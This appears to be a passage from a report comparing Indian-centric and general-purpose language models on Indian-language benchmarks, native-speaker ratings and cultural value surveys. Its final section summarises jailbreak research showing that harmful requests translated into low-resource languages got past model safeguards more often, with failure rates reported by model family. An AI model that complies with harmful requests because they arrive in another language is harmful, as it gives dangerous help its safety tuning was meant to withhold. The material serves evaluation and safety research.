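The best general-purpose models lost only 5 or 6 points. Larger models do better up to a certain size, as in BHRAM-IL. Gemma 3 retained 40% of its English score at 1 billion parameters, 73% at 4 billion and 86% at both 12 and 27 billion. But models of the same size can also differ. Llama 3.3 70B beat Llama 3.1 70B by 11 points in the Indian languages and by only 3 in English.

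Cohere built Aya Expanse as a multilingual model, but the 32-billion-parameter version retained 91% of its English score in Hindi and 34% in Telugu. Presumably its training included much more Hindi than Telugu, so it matters which languages a developer had in mind. A model built for India could have the same problem with India's smaller languages.

For Hindi, scores fell most when the prompt was in Hindi but asked for a reply in English, often with rules about capital letters. The loss was 28 points compared with the same request in English. Some models replied in Hindi anyway, and others replied in English but ignored the rule about capitals. For other kinds of condition, the loss was 11 to 16 points.

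These scores may be inaccurate because the program that checked the answers had faults. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, the Indian research group behind IndicIFEval, audited it in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026). Among the benchmark's roughly 11,000 items, they found 2,171 where the program never enforced a condition and another 531 where it could not detect word boundaries in an Indian script. The first fault makes scores too high and the second probably makes them too low, so the overall effect on the language gap is unclear. They repaired the checks and released the result as version 1.5.

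### A wider comparison of ten models

NVIDIA and AI4Bharat then ran the repaired benchmark, along with tests of other abilities, on ten open-weight models in October 2026. Three of the ten are Indian-centric: two sizes of Sarvam, and Evon from the company Gnani. The table gives scores in Indian languages for those three and for four of the general-purpose models. The scales differ between columns.

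| Model | Instructions | Indian exam questions | Advanced science | Translation from English | Usefulness in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | 82.9 | 84.4 | 72.5 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Sarvam 30B | 45.5 | 74.7 | 59.7 | 2.8 | 63.1 |
| Gnani Evon 30B | 50.3 | 80.0 | 64.4 | 17.0 | 22.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.0 | 87.6 | 84.4 | 58.7 | 77.6 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 85.3 | 87.2 | 82.9 | 59.8 | 65.3 |
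| Qwen3 30B | 66.7 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 10.8 | 31.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super 120B | 61.1 | 90.1 | 88.2 | 33.6 | 52.2 |

The team concludes that specialised Indian models compete well on some tasks but "do not consistently outperform broadly multilingual models". Sarvam 105B came first in chat and in this test of translation into Indian languages, where it led by more than 20 points. It was slightly behind Gemma 4 31B in following instructions and well behind it in science, although Gemma has less than a third as many parameters.

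The smaller Indian-centric models did much worse. Sarvam 30B had the lowest instruction-following score of all ten models and Evon the second lowest, while Gemma and Meta's Muse Glimmer, which are similar in size, scored about 85. The two Sarvam models scored 37 points apart on this test, so whether a model is Indian-centric does little to predict how well it follows instructions in Indian languages.

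All ten models answered the exam questions better in English than they did, on average, in Indian languages. The team also published English and Indian-language scores for another test, IndicQuest, which allow a rough calculation of how much each model lost. Sarvam 105B scored 59.3 in English and 51.2 in Indian languages, retaining 86% of its English score. Gemma 4 31B retained 94% and Muse Glimmer 95%. At the smaller size, Sarvam 30B retained 80% and Qwen3 78%, practically a tie. These percentages show no sign of a general advantage for Indian-centric models, though small differences between them should not count for much because the team treats only the exam questions as directly comparable across languages.

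Another reason for caution is that NVIDIA was partly testing its own Nemotron models, though they did poorly in chat. The grading may also have favoured Gemma, because a Gemini model graded the chat answers and Google makes both Gemini and Gemma.

Many of the tests are also machine translations from English. Native speakers reviewed a fifth of the translations that had passed the automatic checks and judged 27% of those they reviewed invalid. The team corrected these, but many similar errors probably remain in the other four fifths. As in BHRAM-IL, such errors inflate the language gap but matter less for comparisons between models.

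### A government benchmark with five items per test

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology reports a better result for an Indian-centric model, Sarvam-M, in *Inspect India Evals* (2026). Of the five open-weight models the ministry tested, Sarvam-M, with 24 billion parameters, tied for first with Gemma 2 27B, at 80% on a combined index of safety and fairness measures. Sarvam-M also beat 32-billion-parameter models on Indian cultural knowledge and on requests about public digital systems such as Aadhaar, the national biometric identity scheme. In the Aadhaar test, a model should explain how to enrol but refuse to help someone fake an identity.

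However, the ministry used only five items per test, or five per language in the knowledge test, which covers 16 languages. One answer changes a five-item score by 20 points, and almost none of the differences between models are statistically significant. Scores on the public-systems test ranged from 20% to 100%, but even the difference between one and five correct answers out of five is only just significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing five models with one another takes ten comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one will show such a difference by chance.

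The ministry's refusal test, in which all five models refused every harmful request, has the same problem. A model that refuses only 55% of harmful requests would refuse five in a row about one time in twenty, so a perfect score can't rule out serious failures in Hindi or Tamil. The ministry has already written 50 harmful prompts for this test and published its software, so a larger version should be easy to run.

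### What causes the language gap

*IndicDBBench* used general-purpose models to test several possible causes of its language gap. If Indian-centric models have no consistent advantage, these tests could help identify what they would have to fix.

The most obvious possible explanation for the gap is bad translation. From a sample reviewed by native speakers, the team estimated that about 8% of its translations into the five Indian languages changed the meaning of the question. If bad translations caused the gap, it should be smaller where the translations are better. The team scored the translations automatically and divided them into three equal groups by score. The gap was 11.1 points in the worst group and 12.2 in the best. The questions in the best group were also slightly harder in English, so this result rules out a strong effect of translation quality but not a weak one.

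Another possibility is word order, since Hindi, Telugu and the other Indian languages in the benchmark put the verb at the end, so a model processes the conditions before the request. The team moved the request to the front and reran 200 tasks per language on three models. Accuracy did not significantly improve in any of the 18 combinations of model and language, and in two it fell by about 7 points. Models seem to do better with natural phrasing than with English word order.

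#### Control languages

The team also translated the questions into six languages from outside India, to see whether the problem was specific to Indian languages. It ran the tests with and without hints, which were short machine-written notes naming the tables, columns and values that a query needs. The table shows the average difference from English:

| Setting | Spanish, French, Italian | Arabic, Chinese, Korean | Indian languages |
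|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 3.5 points lower | 12.3 points lower | 13.0 points lower |
| Hints | 1.7 points higher | 2.2 points lower | 10.4 points lower |
| Hints, and building the query in steps | 1.9 points higher | No difference | 3.7 points lower |

Without hints, Arabic, Chinese and Korean did almost as badly as the Indian languages. Much of that gap probably comes from the difficulty of matching words in a non-Latin script to English column names. With hints, the gap nearly disappeared for those three languages, but most of it remained for the Indian ones. The team attributes the remaining gap to scarce Indian-language pretraining data and the difficulty of linking Indian administrative terms to an English database.

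This explanation is plausible, but the team reached it by ruling out alternatives, without varying the pretraining data. The six control languages all have plenty of data, and the Indian results come from different tasks. The scores are also noisy. With hints, Llama 3.3 scored 8 points higher in Spanish than in English, which surely doesn't reflect better comprehension of Spanish.

In another experiment, the team gave two models the correct tables and the exact values to search for. This helped in every language, including English, so the gap changed little. It narrowed from 12.3 to 10.6 points for Qwen3 8B and widened from 11.0 to 11.4 for Llama 3.3 70B.

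#### The cost of extra tokens

The extra tokens that Indian scripts need could also make questions harder to understand. With Llama 3.3's tokeniser, a question in Telugu needs on average 8.7 times as many tokens as its English original. Many of those tokens stand for less than one written character. To find the right column, the model has to match a long run of these fragments to an English word. Telugu also had the benchmark's largest loss, at 12.8 points.

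The other languages fit this explanation less well. Averaged over four tokenisers, Tamil needs 5.4 times as many tokens as English and Hindi needs 3.3 times as many, yet Hindi lost more points (9.1, compared with 8.3 for Tamil). Across the five Indian languages and Hinglish (Hindi mixed with English and written in Latin letters), the correlation between token counts and losses is 0.70, which is not statistically significant with so few languages. Without Hinglish, it falls to 0.47.

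The team also notes that DeepSeek V3.2 splits Indian text the least of the four models in the main experiment and had the smallest gaps, from 0.7 to 5.6 points. But the benchmark's main results show DeepSeek losing 4 to 13 points in the same setting, so it is hard to know how far to trust this comparison.

A correlation between tokenisation and scores would not show that poor tokenisation causes the losses, because a language with little text in the training data tends to get both poor tokenisation and poor coverage in pretraining, and either could lower its scores. Separating the two would require training the same model on the same text with two tokenisers. There is one hint that tokenisation is not the main cause of every loss. Krutrim-2, an Indian-centric model, probably shares a tokeniser with Mistral-NeMo, but their scores in BHRAM-IL fell by very different amounts when the prompt language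 changed.

### Facts that models know but fail to reach

A model that gets a question wrong in Hindi may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but be unable to use it in Hindi. Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) used their benchmark IndicKLAR to distinguish these cases. They asked nine general-purpose models 2,619 factual questions in English and 18 Indian languages. One question was about the official language of the Kingdom of Sicily.

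For 11 of the languages, they also made a mixed version that keeps the Indian language's grammar and script but replaces the main content words with English ones in Latin letters. Many people in India mix languages similarly when they write online.

On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy was up to about 0.50 lower in an Indian language than in English. With mixed questions, accuracy came within about 0.05 of the English score on average. The researchers had not retrained the models or given them any new information about the answers. The models must therefore have learned most of these facts already, and the native-language wording kept them from retrieving those facts.

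One might object that a mixed question is easier simply because part of it is in English. But Mazumder and colleagues also tried leaving the question entirely in the Indian language and telling the model to convert it to English internally, then output only the answer. These are the results for Hindi and Odia:

| Model | English | Hindi, before → after | Odia, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.87 | 0.72 → 0.87 | 0.52 → 0.76 |
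| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.59 → 0.79 | 0.35 → 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.84 | 0.52 → 0.83 | 0.30 → 0.62 |

In Hindi, one extra instruction to use English internally closed nearly the whole gap for two of the models and most of it for the third. But the method needs a reasonably capable model. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters got slightly worse in Hindi when given this instruction.

Writing the Indian-language questions in Latin letters, without translating any words, improved accuracy much less than mixed questions did, so the change of script alone does not explain the improvement. The names of people and places seem to matter most. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B did better with English names in a native-language sentence than with native-language names in an English sentence. A model may have learned a good deal about Sicily but fail to connect it with the Hindi spelling of its name.

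This makes at least part of the language gap look easier to fix. If a model already knows the facts, a developer may not need to teach it every one again in Hindi. Training that links Hindi names and phrasing to what the model knows might be enough, and instruction tuning could plausibly provide some of that. Odia is a harder case, since all three models still scored well below their English results after the extra instruction. They may have seen too little Odia to recognise many of the names, which would suggest that the problem lies in pretraining.

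#### An Indian-centric model on the same questions

Mazumder and colleagues also tested Sarvam-1, an older Indian-centric model, and its scores are some of the better evidence for an Indian-centric advantage. The table averages native-language accuracy over Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia and Punjabi:

| Model | English | Seven Indian languages | Language gap | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
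| Sarvam-1 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 75% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 58% |

Sarvam-1 retained more of its English score than every general-purpose model in the study except Gemma 3 12B. Unlike Sarvam 105B in the database test, it also scored well in absolute terms, averaging higher in the Indian languages than Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 14B. Its lead over those two models was largest in Gujarati, where it scored 0.61 against 0.48 for Llama and 0.42 for Qwen.

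The most likely reason is pretraining. According to NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, Sarvam's developers report training the model on about 2 trillion tokens of text in ten Indian languages. The comparison can't prove this, because the models differ in many other ways.

Even with all that text, Sarvam-1 had the same trouble retrieving information it had learned. Its accuracy in Hindi rose from 0.44 to 0.73 when the questions mixed in English words, almost matching its English score of 0.74. It also scored lower in Hindi than in the other Indian languages, although more text is available in Hindi. The questions may be part of the problem, because the researchers produced them by machine-translating a fixed set of templates, and some of the Hindi is awkward.

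All the general-purpose models in this study have 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the gap may be smaller in today's largest models. The questions come from an existing English collection about well-known people and places, which models have probably read about many times in English. Mixing in English words would not help with local facts that were missing from the pretraining data.

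## What native speakers and value surveys show

Most questions in these benchmarks were first written in English. Their Marathi translations test whether a model understands the language, but not whether it can help with what Marathi speakers want to know. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of models in ten Indian languages, lists this lack of local nuance as one reason multilingual models are hard to evaluate.

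The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which tries to involve the public in evaluating AI, gives an example in *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*. A woman writes, in Hindi mixed with English, that her husband sometimes hits her. She wants to be safe but doesn't want to send him to jail. The chatbot replies in English, citing a section of the domestic violence law and telling her to go to a protection officer or a magistrate. The reply is legally correct and would probably pass a test of legal knowledge, but it ignores her worry about jail. A better reply would give her the number of a confidential helpline, or explain that a protection order is separate from a prison sentence.

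### Questions written by native speakers

In *Samiksha*, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues collected 23,785 questions in ten Indian languages and Indian English. They first asked 14 civil society organisations in health, law, education and finance what people want to know. Half of these organisations already ran chatbots. Paid native speakers then wrote questions on the resulting topics, and reviewers rejected any that sounded like exam questions. In one, a Kannada speaker who has diabetes and dislikes taking tablets asks how to manage without them.

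Questions like this have no single right answer, so the team asked native speakers to rate the responses on content, language, trustworthiness and knowledge of the local context. Each rating runs from 1 to 3. For content and language, a response gets 3 if it has no problems, 2 if it has one, and 1 if it has two or more. The overall score is the average of the four ratings. In a separate task, raters saw two responses to the same question and chose the better one.

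GPT-5 came last of 14 models when raters scored responses one at a time, but second when they compared pairs. Qwen3 235B came first in the individual scores and Gemma 3 27B in the paired comparisons. GPT-5's responses were long and full of jargon, which may explain the gap between its two rankings. Raters looking for problems count that against a response, but the same response may seem more thorough next to a shorter one.

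The individual scores also look too high. They averaged 2.57 out of 3, yet raters called both responses bad in 24% of the pairs and both good in fewer than 1%.

#### What human judgement adds and costs

Bhat and colleagues also had four language models score the responses using the same criteria, and these automated judges ranked GPT-5 first. Overall, the human and automated rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's τ of 0.27, where 1 would mean an identical order. When the team gave one judge, Sarvam-M, some examples of human ratings, it moved GPT-5 down to sixth. A developer who relied on automated judges alone could train a model towards responses that Indian users like less.

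Reading the responses also revealed problems that an accuracy score would miss. Some answers to Bengali questions about paying bills described mobile wallets used in Bangladesh. This was a reasonable guess because the prompts didn't say where the user lived, but it would not help someone in India. Some Gujarati responses translated English idioms such as "stepping stone" word for word.

But human judgement is expensive, and the team needed about 150,000 assessments. It is also limited by what raters know. Raters in a pilot study on healthcare found it hard to tell whether answers were correct, so the team instead asked whether they would trust the answer. A confident but wrong answer could still score well. Checking facts takes experts, and the team could involve only 11, in small workshops. The health experts warned that in urgent cases, advice to see a doctor should not come with suggestions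 of yoga or home remedies, because frightened people may then put off seeing one.

#### How the Indian-centric models did

Samiksha included four Indian-centric models: Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2, Nanda and Param-1. The team left Nanda and Param-1 out of the human ratings because their responses were too poor. Nanda answered in Latin letters, and Param-1's Hindi was inconsistent. The only other model left out was the general-purpose GPT-OSS 120B.

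Sarvam-M and Krutrim-2 did well enough to be rated, but neither led. Four Qwen models and Llama 4 Maverick seem to have taken the top five places in the individual scores. Kimi K2, a general-purpose model from China, scored highest even on knowledge of the local context, where a model built for India should have its best chance. But only 0.25 points separated the best and worst of the 14 models overall, so the India-centric models can't have been far behind.

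### Questions written by experts

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents a benchmark of 2,278 questions by 261 Indian experts, including journalists and scholars. They wrote the questions directly in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, on ten subjects ranging from food to law. For each question, an expert also listed what a good answer should include or avoid and assigned points to each item. A language model checks which items a response satisfies, and the score is the share of points earned. Question-specific criteria should make this grader more reliable than Samiksha's automated judges, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't compare it with human graders.

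At the launch in November 2025, GPT-5 scored 34.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 34.3%, Grok 4 28.5% and GPT-4o 20.3%, according to the Indian education site Adda247. The scores were low partly because OpenAI kept only the questions that most of its own strongest models had failed. This selection may also have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage against others. GPT-5 scored 91 in Hindi on a multilingual reasoning index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, but the gap between its two scores does not by itself show that it knew Hindi but knew little about India. The launch scores covered no Indian-centric models, so they can't show how those compare with non-Indian ones. Developers have since released several newer generations of models.

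### Comparing models with surveys of Indians

In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) tested six Indian-centric and six general-purpose models for knowledge of Indian life and for whether their answers to questions about values match those of Indians. They conclude that the Indian-centric models match Indian values and practices no better than the general-purpose ones, and that a US respondent is a closer proxy for Indian values than any Indian-centric model.

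#### Distance on a map of values

The claim about US respondents comes from the World Values Survey, which interviews people in about 120 countries. Social scientists use ten of its questions to place each country on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. Agarwal and colleagues asked each model these ten questions, such as how important God is in its life, 100 times each. They then placed the model on the map and measured its straight-line distance from India:

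$$d = \sqrt{(x_{\text{model}} - x_{\text{India}})^2 + (y_{\text{model}} - y_{\text{India}})^2}$$

When the questions were in English and didn't mention India, the United States was closer to India than any of the Indian-centric models was. With some other prompts, Sarvam-M was closer to India than the United States was. But Mistral 3.1, the general-purpose model that Sarvam-M is based on, was closer still, so Sarvam-M's Indian training probably doesn't explain its position.

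#### Similarity of opinions

The second test used 94 questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys on which Indians and Americans differ. For each question, the team compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers, $P$, with the shares of people who chose them, $Q$. With $M$ as the average of the two, their similarity is

$$\text{Sim}(P,Q) = 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum P \log_2\frac{P}{M} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum Q \log_2\frac{Q}{M}}$$

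This is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap at all. The team then calculated which country a model leans towards, as a share of the largest possible lean:

$$\text{lean} = \frac{\text{Sim}(\text{model}, \text{India}) - \text{Sim}(\text{model}, \text{US})}{1 - \text{Sim}(\text{India}, \text{US})}$$

With the questions in English, no model leaned significantly towards India, and Sarvam-M leaned 22% of the way towards the United States. Hindi prompts made two of the Indian-centric models lean towards India, but only by 7% and 4%.

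The similarities themselves are more favourable to the Indian-centric models. The table gives them for all six and for the three general-purpose models that came closest to Indian opinion:

| Model | Type | Similarity to Indians | Similarity to Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gajendra 7B | Indian-centric | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Aryabhatta 8B | Indian-centric | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Airavata 7B | Indian-centric | 0.58 | 0.59 |
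| Nanda 10B | Indian-centric | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Sarvam-M 24B | Indian-centric | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Krutrim-2 12B | Indian-centric | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2 7B | General-purpose | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General-purpose | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | General-purpose | 0.33 | 0.43 |

On this measure, US respondents had a similarity of 0.48 to Indian respondents. Four of the six Indian-centric models scored higher, which makes them closer proxies for Indians than US respondents are. Those four also scored higher than every general-purpose model in this test.

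A model can also get a high similarity without favoring any answer. Indian respondents were split on whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country, with 30% answering "very good", 17% answering "very bad", and 19% refusing to answer. A model that gave all five options the same probability would have a similarity of about 0.86 to Indians on this question and about 0.47 to Americans. Sarvam-M put 98% of its probability on "very bad", so its similarity to Indians was about 0.23.

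Something like this may explain why Gajendra and Airavata are at the top of the table. They were about equally similar to both countries and did little better than guessing on etiquette questions, so their high similarity to Indians is weak evidence that they learned Indian opinions.

#### Customs and etiquette

The team also used multiple-choice questions about customs and etiquette that people from each country had written or checked. Every model did better on US customs than on Indian ones, but the US questions may have been easier. Comparing Indian-centric models with the general-purpose models they were built from is more informative, because both answer the same Indian questions. Three of the four Indian-centric models compared did worse than their base models, and the fourth gained 3 points.

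Sarvam-M had the largest loss on etiquette, from 61% to 35% when the question named the country but gave no further hint. For example, its base model correctly answered that a guest in India may not pass the salt with only the left hand, while Sarvam-M answered that the guest may. There were only 29 Indian etiquette questions, but a loss of seven or eight of them is hard to dismiss. Sarvam-M's 2-point loss on customs is less than one question out of 46. In contrast, *Inspect India Evals* found that Sarvam-M scored 60% on Indian cultural knowledge while four general-purpose models scored 10% to 30%, but that test was also very small.

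#### The proposed cause

Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of text that reflects Indian culture, especially in pretraining. Western users wrote most of the web text that models learn from, and later tuning on a small amount of Indian data doesn't offset this. Much of that tuning data consists of American questions translated into Hindi, because the developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English instruction datasets.

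This explanation is plausible, but the team trained no models to test it. The team also treats Krutrim-2 as apparently trained from scratch in India, which would make its US lean surprising. If Krutrim-2 started from Mistral-NeMo's weights, as seems likely, the lean fits the explanation better.

### Can a survey measure a model's values?

When a person tells the World Values Survey that God is very important, the answer describes their life outside the survey. A language model has no such life to describe, and its answer may change with the wording or the order of the options. Agarwal and colleagues, citing Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, acknowledge that results depend on the task. They averaged over different prompts on the map and different option orders in the multiple-choice tests. This removes some of the noise, but it can't show that a multiple-choice answer predicts what a model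 will do when someone asks it for help.

Of the Indian-centric models, Sarvam-M was the closest to India on the map, but it leaned clearly towards the United States in the opinion test. This gives some reason to doubt that the two tests measure the same underlying values.

It is also unclear which Indians a model should match. Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, asked people in five regions of India about everyday customs. Of the 132 questions on which each region had a clear answer, all five regions agreed on only 52. The study may overstate the differences because it had just five people per region and defined agreement strictly, but a national average clearly hides a lot of regional variation. Even matching the average perfectly might not be a good goal. More than half of the Indian respondents said military rule would be good, and it isn't obvious that a model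 should express that view.

#### The writing study

Agarwal and colleagues' best reply to the objection is an experiment that doesn't ask models for opinions. They had 115 Indians write short pieces on subjects such as a favourite food or festival, some alone and others with suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed.

Of Sarvam-M's first suggestions for foods and public figures, 92% were not Indian, including pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. It suggested Diwali as a festival where GPT-4o suggested Christmas, but it proposed a barbecue to one participant writing about India's Independence Day. When the team told Sarvam-M that the user was Indian, all its first suggestions became Indian, but the descriptions still read like a tourist brochure, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

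The team also measured how similar the finished essays were to those of people who wrote alone. Average similarity was 0.575 with Sarvam-M and 0.559 with GPT-4o, a small but statistically significant advantage for the Indian-centric model.

This is good evidence that the problem goes beyond multiple-choice questions. But it concerns cultural references and style, so it can't confirm what the surveys found about religion or military rule. The team also tested only one Indian-centric model, and the suggestions they quote are in English, so Sarvam-M might do better with people writing in Hindi.

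#### Fluency without local knowledge

Agarwal and colleagues did not measure fluency, despite the paper's title. They dropped fully Hindi prompts from most of their tests because most of the models followed Hindi instructions poorly. Samiksha is better evidence on this point because the same native speakers rated both language and local knowledge. Gemma 3 27B scored best on language and Kimi K2 scored best on local knowledge, where the models differed most. A model can therefore write an Indian language well and still know too little about its speakers' lives. It may also give opinions that few of them share, but the evidence is weaker because it depends on surveys designed for people.

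## How refusal of harmful requests varies by language

A model that writes good Hindi may help with a harmful request in Hindi that it would refuse in English. Developers do most of their safety tuning in English, so refusal in many other languages depends on cross-lingual transfer, meaning that what the model learned in English carries over. In the first tests, this transfer often failed. Newer tests have had more mixed results, partly because researchers have chosen different languages and counted refusals differently.

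### The first measurements

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) tested GPT-4 on harmful English requests translated into other languages. Under 1% of the English originals got past its safeguards, compared with 79% in low-resource languages. A request counted toward the 79% if it succeeded in any one of several languages, so the rate for a single language was lower. Lemofouet and colleagues put the rate for high-resource languages below 15%.

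*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests, each in ten languages. Requests in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to draw harmful content from a model, even when the user wasn't trying to bypass its safeguards.

*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced XSafety, a benchmark of about 28,000 prompts in ten languages. All four models tested were less safe in other languages than in English, and they were least safe in Bengali, Hindi and Japanese. The paper describes these three languages as very low-resource in the models' pretraining data, although Hindi has far more text available than most languages.

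Developers have long since replaced these models, but researchers still use both sets of requests.

### Sixty-one configurations in ten languages

In the most detailed recent study, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues from Stanford (2026) tested 16 models from five families. They ran most of the models at four levels of output randomness, which gave 61 configurations. They sent each configuration every MultiJail request ten times in each of the ten languages and collected 1.9 million responses.

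GPT-5.2 judged the responses on a scale from 5 (a clear refusal) to 1 (directly usable help with something harmful). Zhang and colleagues counted a 4 or 5 as safe and anything from 1 to 3 as a failure, and they set aside the 0.7% of responses that were missing or incoherent. The table gives the range of failure rates within each family, averaged over all ten languages:

| Family | Configurations | Failure rate | Least safe in English |
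|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 5 | 2.3% to 4.4% | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9% to 3.0% | 4 |
| GPT | 12 | 4.2% to 6.6% | 0 |
| Gemini | 24 | 3.5% to 11.8% | 0 |
| Grok | 16 | 5.3% to 28.1% | 16 |

Most of these models are small or older, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results may not hold for the largest current ones.

#### A formula for separating the causes

A failure rate alone doesn't show why a model failed. The model might have weak safeguards in general, the language might be hard for every model, or one request might cause trouble in one language. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. For model $j$, request $i$ and language $L$, their formula is

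$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50% and 3 becoming 95%. The other terms are:

- $\theta_j$, the model's overall robustness;
- $\delta_{jL}$, how much more or less robust this model is in language $L$ than in English;
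- $\beta_i$, how hard the request is to handle safely in English;
- $\gamma_L$, the extra difficulty of language $L$ for all models and requests;
- $\tau_{iL}$, the extra difficulty of this particular request in this language, once the other terms have been accounted for;
- $\alpha_i$, how sharply the request separates robust models from weak ones.

In an invented example, a request has $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0$, and a model has $\theta = 1.5$. The three language-dependent terms are zero by definition in English, so the probability of a safe response is $\sigma(2 \times 1.5) = \sigma(3)$, or 95%.

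Now suppose the request is in Swahili. The model is slightly weaker in Swahili ($\delta = -0.2$), and the language is slightly harder for all models ($\gamma = 0.3$). The probability of refusal becomes $\sigma(2 \times (1.3 - 0.3)) = \sigma(2)$, or 88%. If there is also a gap specific to this request in Swahili ($\tau = 1$), the probability falls to $\sigma(0)$, or 50%. Most of the fall from 95% to 50% comes from that gap, but a developer who saw only the total fall might conclude that the model needs more Swahili safety training in general.

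A language that is harder for every request looks the same in the data as one in which every request has its own gap. To tell them apart, Zhang and colleagues chose the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages, assumed their gaps were close to zero, and used them to set the scale. For the other requests, the method keeps the gap near zero unless the data clearly support a larger one.

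In simulations meant to resemble the real data, this procedure wrongly chose some requests that had real gaps. They made up about 9% of the 40 when a quarter of all requests had real gaps, and 27% when half did. The split between $\gamma$ and $\tau$ is therefore less reliable than the raw failure rates.

The formula predicts well even for a language left out of the fitting. It gave a randomly chosen safe response a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsafe one 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a model family left out of the fitting, though, looking up how often other models failed the same request in the same language worked slightly better.

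#### Which requests cause trouble in which languages

After adjusting for each language's general difficulty, 44% of requests were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. The share was 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. This agrees with the earlier finding that low-resource languages have more weak spots, even where a model's average failure rate is no higher.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the largest gaps are concentrated in requests about weapons and physical crimes such as theft, while requests about discrimination have smaller gaps. Theft ranks highest largely because of one request. Of the 100 largest gaps, 18 concern theft and average 4.0, but at least eight of them come from the same request in different languages. Without those eight, theft would average about 2.1, below weapons (2.7) and close to discrimination (2.2). Native speakers later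 found that the Bengali version of that request is a mistranslation.

#### Models that were least safe in English

Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations failed more often in English than in any other language. Most of these were Grok configurations. Grok's failure rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali, its safest language. In the eight configurations that answered without a reasoning step, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. GPT models followed the older pattern, often doing worst in Swahili or Javanese.

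The count of 22 overstates how common this is, because configurations of the same model usually give similar results. Counting each model once, 6 of the 16 were least safe in English, and 4 of those 6 are versions of Grok. DeepSeek failed so rarely in any language that its differences between languages are probably small. English also had the highest failure rate averaged over all configurations, but a quarter of the configurations were Grok's, and their failure rates were by far the highest.

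The team repeated the test on part of XSafety, with 53 configurations and one attempt per request. Again 22 were least safe in English, but eight GPT configurations had joined the group and eight Grok configurations had left it. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the reversal is not specific to Grok on MultiJail. It also suggests that the language in which a model is least safe can depend on the requests.

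The researchers have no firm explanation for the reversal. The MultiJail requests were originally written in English, so their wording may be more effective in English. But GPT models mostly showed the opposite pattern on the same requests, so how each company trains its models probably plays a part.

#### Could the reversal be an error?

Grok might seem safer in Javanese only because it understands less Javanese. To check, the team had GPT-4.1 mini look for responses in which Grok had failed to understand the language, then removed those responses along with any that the provider had blocked:

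| Language | Grok's failure rate | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 12.5% |

English stayed at least 6 points above the other languages, so failure to understand the requests explains very little. The check would not detect a model that understood a request but wrote too poorly to help much. However, the team read 300 pairs of responses from the models that did worst in English, and found that the English responses gave detailed help while those in low-resource languages were short refusals.

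Translation errors are also a weak explanation. Native speakers rated all 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found significant errors in 40 and smaller but noticeable problems in another 66. Better translations had slightly smaller gaps, but quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$. A few severe errors did have large effects. One turned a question about car theft into a question about warming up a car, and the judge marked 57% of the responses to the Bengali version as unsafe, probably because of the flawed dataset rather than a safety failure in the models.

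Errors by the judge, GPT-5.2, are harder to rule out. Two of the researchers rated 300 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on whether a response was safe 93% and 97% of the time. But they rated only 30 responses per language and used Google Translate for most of the languages. When Claude and Gemini models judged a larger sample, agreement between the three judges was lowest in Javanese and Bengali. Judging errors alone could explain Grok's 10-point difference between English and Bengali only if GPT-5.2 had missed nearly half of the unsafe Bengali answers. That seems unlikely, but a sample of 30 is too small to exclude it.

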